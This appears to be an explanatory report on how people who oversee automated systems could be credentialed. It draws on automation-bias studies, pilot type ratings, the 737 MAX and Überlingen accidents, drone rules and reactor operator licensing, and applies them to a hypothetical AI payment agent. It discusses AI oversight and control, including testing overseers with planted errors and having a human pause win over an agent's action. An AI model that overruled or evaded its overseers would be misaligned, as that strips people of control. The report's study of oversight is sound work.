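| | Sports medicine specialists | Sports medicine trainees | General orthopaedic doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clinicians | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Years of practice after residency | 5–10 | 1–3 | 5–10 |
| Accuracy without AI | 96.5% | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy with AI | 98.2% | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Errors the AI corrected, per person | 4.4 | 15.7 | 36.1 |
| Times the AI misled them, per person | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
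| Share of errors with AI help due to being misled | 42% | 41% | 51% |

The general orthopaedic doctors had practised for as long as the specialists, but the AI misled them almost three times as often. It also misled them more often than it misled the trainees, who had fewer years of practice but more relevant training. Subject expertise, not years in medicine, protected people here. One weakness of the comparison is that all nine specialists worked at the hospital that supplied the scans. The specialists made few errors, but being misled by the AI accounted for about the same share of those as of everyone else's errors.

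*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a harsher test by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% respectively. The most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when the advice was wrong, but still got more than half of those cases wrong.

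Training level made an even larger difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which gave written breast-imaging cases to 20 radiology residents. The odds of automation bias were about eleven times lower at the higher level of training (odds ratio 0.09). The size of that effect is very uncertain because the sample was small and the residents saw no actual images.

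A much larger experiment, reported in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), appears to contradict these results. It tested 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. None of years of experience, subspecialty or familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted how AI help would affect a radiologist. The two findings may be compatible, because Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI help, while Dratsch and colleagues isolated the cases in which the advice was wrong. In the knee experiment, the specialists lost less to the AI's mistakes but also gained far less from its correct answers. An employer choosing someone to catch errors should therefore look at how that person performs when the AI is wrong, because their average result with AI help can hide this.

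### What the software did not know

Human overrides helped in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and use a computed risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

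The screeners didn't need to know about the fault to doubt a score. The score came from administrative records, while the screener had also heard what the caller said about the child. An alarming account was therefore a reason to doubt a low score. The purchasing manager at the furniture company has the same kind of advantage over the payment agent if she remembers whether anyone agreed to pay for a year's timber in advance.

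The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also did better when they had contextual information, and the best bail judges made good use of facts that weren't in the algorithm. But access to extra facts isn't enough, since the weaker judges had the same reports as the better ones and made worse decisions with them. An overseer needs information the system lacks and must also be able to tell whether it matters.

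People sometimes override a system because they disagree with its aims, rather than its predictions. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Virginia's sentencing tool would have lengthened sentences for young people, but judges departed from it often enough to soften that effect. Judges using a risk tool in the same state also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. A single measure of accuracy would leave out much of this, so whoever scores an overseer's decisions must first decide what the overrides are meant to achieve.

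### Whether training or familiarity helps

A short course may not be enough to teach experts when to override AI. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

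The course didn't make the physicians immune. It may still have helped them, but the trial couldn't test this because everyone in it had taken the course. To find out, researchers would have to assign the training at random and compare both how many planted errors people caught and how much correct advice they rejected. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* surveys published reviews and finds that they generally recommend remedies such as training without assessing how well the remedies work, though it adds that individual experiments do exist.

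Knowing a particular system's weaknesses didn't fully protect people either. Before the knee experiment, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the AI was at each level of confidence, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it when its confidence was low. The clinicians still did worse with the AI than without it when its confidence was only 25%. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them, so overseers' opinions of their own vigilance are poor evidence of it.

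Hiding the AI's diagnosis on the riskiest scans looked more promising than warning the clinicians. The researchers estimated that hiding it on the 16 riskiest would have prevented about 42% of the cases in which the AI misled someone, but also about 3% of the cases in which it corrected someone. They calculated this from the existing answers, without rerunning the experiment.

Longer use of a system changes how often people override it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked over 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less careful as each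 radiologist's monthly scans nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but a rejection rate can't show which rejections were correct. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none, though all presumably had the required medical qualifications.

How people use an AI's advice may matter more than how much they know about AI. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-assisted selection of job candidates, how thoroughly people verified the AI's suggestions affected the quality of their decisions. A clerk can know exactly how the payment agent goes wrong but be too busy to open the invoice and check it.

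The systems in these experiments are now old. The bail algorithm was a points system last used in early 2020, and OpenAI has long had better models than ChatGPT-4o. Comparisons between people and software go out of date quickly, because a better system leaves fewer errors for a person to correct. Experiments with planted errors stay relevant longer, since they measure how people react to bad advice whatever its source. But a stronger model's remaining mistakes may be harder to notice than the ones researchers planted in 2025.

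### What a credential could identify

Skill at spotting errors has the most direct evidence linking it to good overrides, partly because researchers identify that skill by looking at the results. Subject expertise helps when it lets someone reach the right answer without the machine, as it did for the knee specialists, or recognise which missing fact matters. Knowledge of the particular system has the least evidence behind it so far, but it may matter more for stopping or taking over an agent, because the person must know what state the agent will leave behind.

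In Angelova and colleagues' study, a credential based on degrees and years of service would have been almost useless to the court for deciding which judges to trust with overrides. Relevant specialist training is a better guide, at least in medicine, and an employer can check it easily. Such training is a reasonable minimum requirement for work in which an untrained person couldn't recognise a correct answer.

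A record of whether each person's past overrides were correct would be better still, but few workplaces could compile one. Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges who decided about 610 cases each on average, and still found most individual estimates too imprecise to show reliably how well a given judge performed. A clerk who vetoes a dozen payments a year will never build up that much evidence. Overrides are easier to check for payments than for bail, because the company can usually find out whether a blocked payment was correct, while a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

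Planting errors is a faster way to gather evidence. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, and half of the cases contained at least one false alarm from the software. An employer could use the same design to certify overseers, testing them on the system they will actually watch. The test would also need plenty of correct outputs, or a candidate could pass by rejecting everything. It would certify a fairly narrow ability. The judges, recruiters and doctors in these studies accepted or rejected one recommendation at a time, with the evidence in front of them, which is close to a veto. Their results are much weaker evidence of who can take over from an agent halfway through a long task.

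## How pilots are qualified for one type of aircraft

Airline pilots routinely take over from automation mid-task. The autopilot flies most of a typical flight, and the crew must be ready to replace it within seconds, in an aircraft that can't stop and wait. For many aircraft, a US pilot in command needs a type rating as well as a general licence, and must keep showing that they can fly that type.

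### Earning the rating

In the US, the eCFR's *§ 61.31 Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires the pilot in command (the captain, on an airliner) to hold a type rating for any turbojet aeroplane, any powered-lift aircraft (which takes off vertically but cruises on wings), and any other aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 12,500 pounds, except balloons and airships. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can add other aircraft when it certifies their design. A pilot without the required rating may not command the aircraft with anyone else aboard, or for pay.

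Smaller aircraft often require only an endorsement, which is an instructor's signed statement in the pilot's logbook. Separate endorsements cover aircraft with engines of more than 200 horsepower, aircraft with tailwheels, and pressurised aircraft that can fly above 25,000 feet. For the last, the pilot must learn how long a person stays conscious without extra oxygen and practise an emergency descent. The FAA has matched each requirement to something that could go wrong in that kind of aircraft. Highly automated aircraft also require specific training. To fly an aircraft with the FAA's "simplified flight controls" designation, a pilot needs training and an endorsement on that exact model.

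Pilots earn a type rating by passing a practical test, which the eCFR's *§ 61.157 Flight proficiency* sets out for holders of the airline transport pilot certificate, the highest US grade. The applicant normally trains on the ground and in flight, and an instructor certifies that the training is complete. The applicant then flies the test in real or simulated instrument conditions, without relying on the view outside. The test runs from preflight preparation to the procedures after landing, and includes stall prevention and emergency operations. If the aircraft can't perform the instrument part, the pilot receives a rating limited to visual flying and can have the limit removed by passing that part later.

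The FAA controls the standard and who may apply it, but leaves much of the examining to others. An airline employee can present a record showing that they completed the airline's FAA-approved training programme for that aircraft. Certain airline proficiency checks also count as the flight test, provided that the examiner is an FAA inspector or someone the FAA has authorised to check that airline's pilots.

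### Keeping it current

A type rating has no expiry date, but a pilot who stops practising or misses a check loses the right to use it. For aircraft that need more than one pilot, three intervals apply.

| What the pilot must have done | Within the last | In which aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Three take-offs and three landings | 90 days | The same type, if it requires a type rating |
| A proficiency check as pilot in command | 12 calendar months | Any turbojet or any aircraft that needs more than one pilot |
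| A proficiency check as pilot in command | 24 calendar months | The particular type |

The 90-day requirement in the eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience* is a rule about recent practice. Nobody grades the landings, so three poor ones satisfy it. The proficiency checks measure how well the pilot flies. The flight-training company Angle of Attack reproduces and explains the rule for these checks in *§ 61.58 — Pilot-in-Command Proficiency Check for Multi-Crew and Turbojet Aircraft*.

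A company pilot who flies two types of business jet can meet both check requirements by alternating jets each year. Checks in the first jet in March 2026, the second in March 2027 and the first again in March 2028 leave no more than 12 months between checks, and no more than 24 months between checks in the same type. A check taken a month early or late counts as taken in the month it was due. Airlines follow separate rules and use different checks.

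A pilot who misses a check may sometimes keep flying. In an experimental jet with several seats, a pilot who has gone more than 12 months without a check may still fly, but may carry only passengers the FAA has authorised for purposes such as training. This limits who is put at risk while still letting the pilot practise.

### Exceptions and emergencies

Under the eCFR, the FAA can let someone fly without the required type rating for up to 60 days, and for up to 60 more if the pilot can't finish in time. The pilot must show that meeting the normal requirement is impracticable, and the FAA must find that limits on the flight can provide an equivalent level of safety. The flight must be noncommercial, stay within the United States, carry only essential crew, and be for training, testing or moving the aircraft. A company could similarly let an uncertified overseer of an AI system work for a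 fixed period with low payment limits, instead of giving a temporary replacement the regular overseer's full authority.

Under the eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command has "final authority" over the aircraft's operation once a flight has begun. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general flight rules in Part 91 as far as necessary, and the FAA can ask for a written report afterwards. According to the FAA's *AIM* (2015), its official manual of flight information and procedures, a pilot who uses this power to deviate from an air traffic controller's clearance must tell the controller as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance, so the people who depend on knowing where the aircraft is learn of the change quickly.

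This emergency power covers the rules of flight, while the type-rating requirement is in a separate part of the regulations, Part 61. The power gives more freedom to a pilot already in command, but it doesn't qualify a passenger as a pilot. Passengers have still had to take over. In May 2022, the pilot of a small Cessna became incapacitated near Florida, and a passenger with no flying experience landed the plane at Palm Beach with radio instructions from a controller who was also a flight instructor. An untrained takeover was the best choice left because an aircraft can't safely stop in midair.

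### The 737 MAX: a valid rating and an unknown function

Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots were qualified on the 737, but before the first crash Boeing's manuals did not explain MCAS, an automatic function that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS could activate repeatedly and relied on one sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor's reading was wrong.

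One type rating can cover several variants of an aircraft, so the FAA has to decide how much training a pilot needs to switch between them. The manufacturer lists the differences in design, systems and procedures, and proposes training. A Flight Standardization Board, a group of FAA pilots and other specialists, evaluates the new variant and sets one of five levels of differences training.

| Level | Minimum form of training |
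|---|---|
| A | Written material the pilot studies alone |
| B | Aided instruction, such as slides or a computer course |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems |
| D | Practice on a device that can reproduce flight manoeuvres |
| E | Practice in a full flight simulator or the aircraft |

The FAA put the MAX under the existing 737 type rating and set Level B training for pilots coming from the previous generation, so they could qualify with a short computer course and no simulator session. Boeing had a strong commercial interest in this result because simulator time is expensive for airlines. The House transportation committee's final investigation report (2020) found that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

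The board made its decision without a full account of MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for the training decision. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted that pilot. The group did not know that engineers had expanded MCAS to work at much lower speeds, and it removed MCAS from its report. An examiner could have tested every 737 pilot on everything in the approved course and still missed the problem, because the course did not cover MCAS.

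Pilots could override MCAS with two switches beside the captain and first officer, which cut electrical power to the motor that moved the tail. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft developed the same fault, and the captain used the switches and flew on to Jakarta. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, he did not record using the switches in the aircraft's log, so the next crew took off without that information. That crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control.

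After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure that used the switches that cut power to the motor. The Ethiopian crew used them, according to that country's preliminary report, but then could not turn the manual wheel meant to replace the motor. The aircraft's high speed made the wheel hard to move. Electrical power to the motor came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Both crews had permission to override the system, but the Ethiopian crew could not complete the takeover even though they knew about the switches.

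Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted MCAS movements had left out the sensor failure that could cause them. A real sensor failure also set off other alarms, including a shaking control column and warnings of conflicting speed readings. Anyone testing a person who oversees an AI system could make the same mistake by planting one wrong payment and showing no other alerts, when a real failure might produce forty alerts and two contradictory balances.

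The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 after changes to the aircraft and the training. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event, and the pilot can always overpower it with the control column. Pilots had to complete new ground training and a simulator session before flying the MAX. Training alone would have been a weak remedy, because it would have left pilots to catch a fault that Boeing could remove. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

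### Überlingen: two orders and no clear rule

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working two stations alone, noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb. TCAS units on nearby aircraft exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so the cargo aircraft's TCAS had instructed its crew to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and the two aircraft collided as both descended. All 71 people aboard died.

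The Tupolev's co-pilot said that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the instructor captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The German investigators' report (2004) found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national rules, manufacturer's guidance and airline instructions based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew's own manual treated TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The controller did not know that either aircraft had received a TCAS instruction, and he repeated his order to descend.

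In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made explicit that a pilot who receives a TCAS instruction to manoeuvre must follow it even if a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the manoeuvre, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. Engineers also improved the system's ability to reverse its instructions when one of the aircraft doesn't comply.

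ICAO's rule puts an automatic system, TCAS, above a licensed human for a few seconds, which counts against the view that a qualified person should always prevail. The rule makes sense because TCAS has coordinated both aircraft and the controller may not know what instructions they have received. But TCAS is a narrow, well-tested system with one job, so the rule is poor support for letting a general-purpose AI agent overrule its overseers. The more useful lesson for AI is to decide beforehand which order wins when two conflict. If the furniture maker's clerk pauses the agent just as the purchasing manager tells it to pay $48,000, the pause should win, because the manager can release the payment a minute later. If two agents have coordinated a delivery and a payment, stopping only one of them may be worse than stopping both.

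### What happens to skill that pilots rarely use

A pilot who watches an autopilot for most of a flight gets little practice at flying by hand. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual instrument approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings in a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Seniority did not make up for the lack of practice, which supports a rule based on recent practice over one based on total years of experience.

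Pilots who rely on automation may lose more of their thinking skills than their hand-eye skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their control handling and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even where they reported little practice. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also did worse on these tasks. The sample was small, but the finding bears directly on AI agents, since an overseer who takes over a half-finished job first has to work out how far the agent has got.

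Air France flight 447 shows how badly a sudden handover from autopilot to crew can go. In June 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover it, and all 228 people aboard died. The co-pilots held the right qualifications, but French investigators found that they had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

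Since 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator practice in recovering from stalls and upsets, and in flying by hand with unreliable speed readings, in slow flight, and on instrument departures and arrivals. The FAA has also moved towards treating hand flying and supervision of the automation as connected skills. Broderick's *New FAA Guidance Seeks To Unify Pilot Competencies* describes draft guidance that grouped both under managing the aircraft's flight path. The FAA issued the final version in 2022, but it is advisory, so an airline can still legally let its pilots hand-fly very little on ordinary flights.

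### Drones without individual pilot certificates

The FAA has proposed dropping the individual pilot certificate for highly automated drones. Its existing rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, require a certified remote pilot, who must pass a written test but not a flying test. The pilot or a visual observer normally has to keep the drone in sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that operators need an individual waiver to fly a drone out of sight, and that the proposed Part 108 would replace those waivers with a standing system of approvals.

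Under Part 108, responsibility for safety would move from the pilot to the operating company. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* ("beyond visual line of sight") describes two jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and proper staff training. Flight coordinators would watch the drones directly and intervene when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. Companies would have to appoint a supervisor, but would appoint flight coordinators "as needed", according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025).

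The proposal drops the type rating's certificate and independent examiner but keeps its machine-specific practice and time limit. According to a summary by Pilot Institute, a drone-training company, a flight coordinator would need at least five hours of supervised experience on the specific make and model, and five hours on it in every 12 months to stay current. Someone who watches three models would therefore need about 15 hours a year. Recreational flyers would be exempt from the five-hour requirement.

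The FAA reasons that the pilot's role shrinks as drones fly themselves. Part 108 drones would have what the proposal calls simplified user interaction, which gives the coordinator only limited ways to control them. A coordinator who can tell a drone to return or land can stop it or redirect it in a limited way, but can't take over and steer it by hand. That person has less to learn and fewer ways to cause a crash. Drone U's *Part 108*, a set of suggested public comments from another training company, recommends keeping manual override for pilots or supervisors in degraded conditions. There is a real safety argument for that, but the company operating the drones would then need someone trained for those emergencies.

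The proposal also addresses problems that a certificate would not solve. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, notes that a company would not be allowed to assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The emergency requirement matters because someone who can comfortably watch twenty working drones may be unable to handle three that have lost their signal. Pilot Institute reports that manufacturers would have to publish a ratio of drones to coordinators, and that staff could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. The Transportation Security Administration would also check coordinators' and supervisors' backgrounds.

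The weak point is that the company would train its own overseers, decide when they are ready and save money by deciding early. The FAA would require a permit for operators with small fleets and lower-risk flights, although a package-delivery permit could cover as many as 100 drones. Larger or riskier operations would need an operating certificate, with a formal training programme and closer FAA oversight. CSIS warns that public confidence could suffer if long-distance flights become routine without enough inspectors or enforcement powers. After the MAX, it is hard to assume that a company will choose to provide expensive training just because it would bear part of the cost of an accident.

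None of this is law yet. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. It missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and the rule was still under review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Much of the public argument has been about collisions with crewed aircraft. Aircraft not broadcasting their position would have to give way to drones in some areas, and the FAA reopened public comments on that issue in January (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final rule may also change the staffing requirements.

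### What an AI credential could borrow

It makes sense to tie a credential to one AI agent, just as a reactor operator's licence covers a particular plant. A clerk who has learned to pause one company's payment agent may wrongly assume that another company's agent also finishes a half-sent transfer before it stops. The furniture maker could also adopt the practical test, by having the clerk stop a copy of the agent halfway through a payment run and then work out which suppliers have been paid. Having the credential expire is just as useful, particularly for takeovers that almost never happen in ordinary work.

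A pilot's 24-month interval would be much too long for someone overseeing an AI system, though, because it depends on the aircraft's design staying stable. The FAA reviews significant changes to a 737 before airlines fly them, whereas an AI provider can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon. An overseer's credential may therefore need to expire when the model changes significantly, as well as on a set date. Differences training is also harder to write for AI. Boeing knew that it had added MCAS and could have listed it. An AI provider can list the changes it meant to make, but retraining can also alter a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended or has yet noticed.

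Aviation also has simulators that engineers have refined for decades and checked against measurements from real flights. Even so, Boeing acknowledged in May 2019 that its MAX simulator software had not properly reproduced some flight conditions, including the force needed to turn the manual wheel that the Ethiopian crew could not turn. An employer testing AI overseers has one advantage, because it can run the actual agent on a dummy bank account instead of simulating the agent. It is harder to simulate what happens around the agent, such as a supplier sending a corrected invoice while the clerk is still deciding whether to press pause.

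## How reactor operators are licensed, and when a lighter licence will do

A US reactor operator's licence covers only certain controls at the plant it names, whereas a pilot's type rating covers every aircraft of one type. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues these operator licences under Part 55 of its regulations (eCFR, *Operators' Licenses*, 2026). Part 55 defines controls as the mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is the chain reaction's tendency to grow or die away. Nobody may operate the controls without a licence, except trainees and fuel handlers working in the presence of a licensed person.

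By that definition, the switch that shuts down the reactor is also a control, so even stopping the reactor is reserved for qualified people. Shutdown alone does not make a reactor safe, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power, and the plant must keep removing it. Whoever stops the reactor therefore has to know which equipment must keep running.

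### Earning and keeping a licence

A person can apply for an operator's licence only if the plant requests the examination and certifies that it needs the operator and that the applicant has finished the plant's training. The applicant must also have made at least five significant changes to reactivity or power, using the plant's own controls or a simulator that reproduces them.

The written examination covers 14 topics, including the physics of fission, emergency procedures and how safety systems fail. The operating test combines a walk through the plant with a session normally held on a simulator. Applicants must interpret alarms, handle normal and emergency conditions, and work as part of a control-room team. Senior operators, who may direct other operators as well as use the controls themselves, must answer questions on seven more topics. These include the plant's legal operating limits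 and the reasons for them, and how to choose the right procedure in an emergency.

The simulator must respond as the real plant would, both in ordinary operation and in accidents. If applicants use it for their five practice changes, it must also model the reactor's most recent load of fuel.

Plants may write both the written examination and the operating test, but the NRC must approve them and can choose to do the work itself. Part 55 lets plants grade the written examination but doesn't give them that power over the operating test. An applicant who fails can try again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

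To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter in a post that requires a licence. Someone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, before working alone again. Ordinary shifts keep operators familiar with the state of the plant but give them little practice in emergencies, so they must pass an operating test every year. They also take a written examination in each requalification programme, which can last up to 24 months. The licence expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company or no longer needs it.

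Requirements are much lighter at research reactors. Operators there need only four hours a quarter, and a lapsed operator can return after six supervised hours.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, licensed operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overrode an automatic system that was working correctly, resulting in the worst accident at a US commercial reactor.

At about four in the morning, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. An indicator light went out because the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

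About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered emergency pumps that forced water into the reactor. The operators were watching the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. That level was rising even though the reactor was losing water, because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, and no instrument showed how much water covered the core. Within minutes they switched off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

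The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have remained minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The commission also found that the plant's training met NRC standards and that its licence candidates had scored above the national average on NRC examinations and operating tests. But the simulator they trained on could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell, the combination that misled them. Their scores were therefore poor evidence of how they would handle a situation the test could not produce.

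The training could have included that situation. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, also cut back emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at low power and they found the leak in about 20 minutes, so it did no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that operators needed new instructions, but the company still had not sent them out by March 1979. A company that tests AI overseers should therefore collect near misses from other users of the same agent and include them in its tests.

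After the accident, the NRC required plants to add a shift technical advisor. NRC (2026), which replies to public comments on new reactor rules, explains that the advisor was originally meant to help the crew recognise and diagnose abnormal conditions. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as a loss of cooling, before they knew the cause. The industry founded its own institute to inspect plants and review their training. In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to regulate training, and a 1987 revision of Part 55 made simulators a standard part of the operating test.

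No US commercial reactor has melted down since. But equipment, instruments and inspections also improved over the same period, so we can't tell from that record how much the licensing changes contributed.

### Breaking the plant's rules in an emergency

A plant's operating licence includes technical specifications, which set limits such as how long the reactor may run with a pump out of service. In a rare emergency, obeying such a limit could make matters worse. Since 1983, section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations has let plant staff depart from a licence condition or technical specification when public safety immediately requires it and they can see no permitted action that would protect people as well. Section 50.54(y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator before anyone acts.

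A pilot in an emergency can break a flight rule without asking anyone. The nuclear rule adds little delay, because plants must have a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is running.

The words "at least" allow people without a licence to make the decision. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, explains that the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available. They need not hold an operator's licence or get a senior operator's agreement. The NRC therefore accepts rank in place of a licence. Plants can be stricter, and an industry template for security plans had the emergency director get a senior operator's approval.

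The template's arrangement seems better, even though it requires two people to agree in a hurry. A manager may know more about conditions outside the plant, but the senior operator is more likely to know how the departure will affect the plant itself. Likewise, the furniture company could let its finance director lift a payment limit in an emergency, as long as someone who knows what the agent is doing at that moment agrees.

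### Plants that don't rely on their operators

Part 53 of the NRC's regulations allows a lighter licence for operators at plants that can limit an accident without human help. It took effect on 29 April 2026, but companies may still license new reactors under the older rules, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. If a Part 53 plant depends on people to limit accidents, its operators need individual licences similar to those under Part 55. If it doesn't, the NRC classes it as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", and its operators can work under a general licence.

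eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) lists five criteria for that class:

- The plant meets the NRC's safety limits without relying on human action.
- A systematic risk assessment shows that it would also handle each of the accidents and abnormal events the company must analyse without human action.
- The company's analysis of which tasks belong to people and which to the plant leaves no function needed for safety to a person.
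- Credible human errors can't disable the safety features, and equipment failures don't force anyone to operate them by hand.
- The plant has adequate layers of backup protection without any important human action.

Three Mile Island would have failed the fourth criterion, because a plant isn't self-reliant if a confused person can undo what its automation does. Its emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators could turn them down by mistake.

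The NRC grants the general licence by regulation, without individual applications. The licence covers anyone whose job at a self-reliant plant may involve the controls, as long as that person follows the rules on matters such as operating procedures and alcohol, according to eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026). The NRC can suspend it for one operator without affecting the others. Section 53.805, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), requires the plant to send the NRC a list of its operators every year and to keep anyone who has not met its training and examination requirements away from the controls.

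The plant trains and examines these operators itself, under the conditions in eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026). Operators must practise on the real controls or a simulator, and anyone who fails a requalification examination must stop work until they pass a retake.

| | Individual licence, Part 55 | General licence, Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
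| How a person gets it | Applies to the NRC | Takes the job and completes the plant's programme |
| What the NRC approves | Each initial examination | The training and examination programmes |
| Medical examination | Every two years | No special requirement |
| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | The plant sets its own rule, and simulator time can count |
| Expiry | After six years, or on leaving the job | On leaving the job |

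Section 53.805 still requires operators with the lighter licence to be able to interpret plant data, evaluate emergency conditions, direct maintenance staff and notify the authorities. They must also be able to start a shutdown from wherever the plant's design requires, although the safety analysis can't assume that they will. The NRC's proposed rule had required an immediate shutdown control at the operator's location only for self-reliant plants. After a commenter pointed out the gap, the NRC extended the requirement to plants that depend on their operators.

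Part 53 is less strict about who or what may refuse a demand for power. In load following, a plant automatically adjusts its output as demand changes. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), which contains section 53.740, permits this only if someone or something can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation or that the equipment can't meet. This may be a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with especially cautious limits, so a plant can follow demand without a human veto. The furniture maker's bank could provide similar protection by automatically refusing any transfer larger than the matching invoice.

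Section 53.740 also allows only licensed operators, including those with a general licence, to use the controls, with exceptions for supervised training and fuel handling. Whoever supervises refuelling usually has to be present and have no other duties, which guards against their being too busy to watch.

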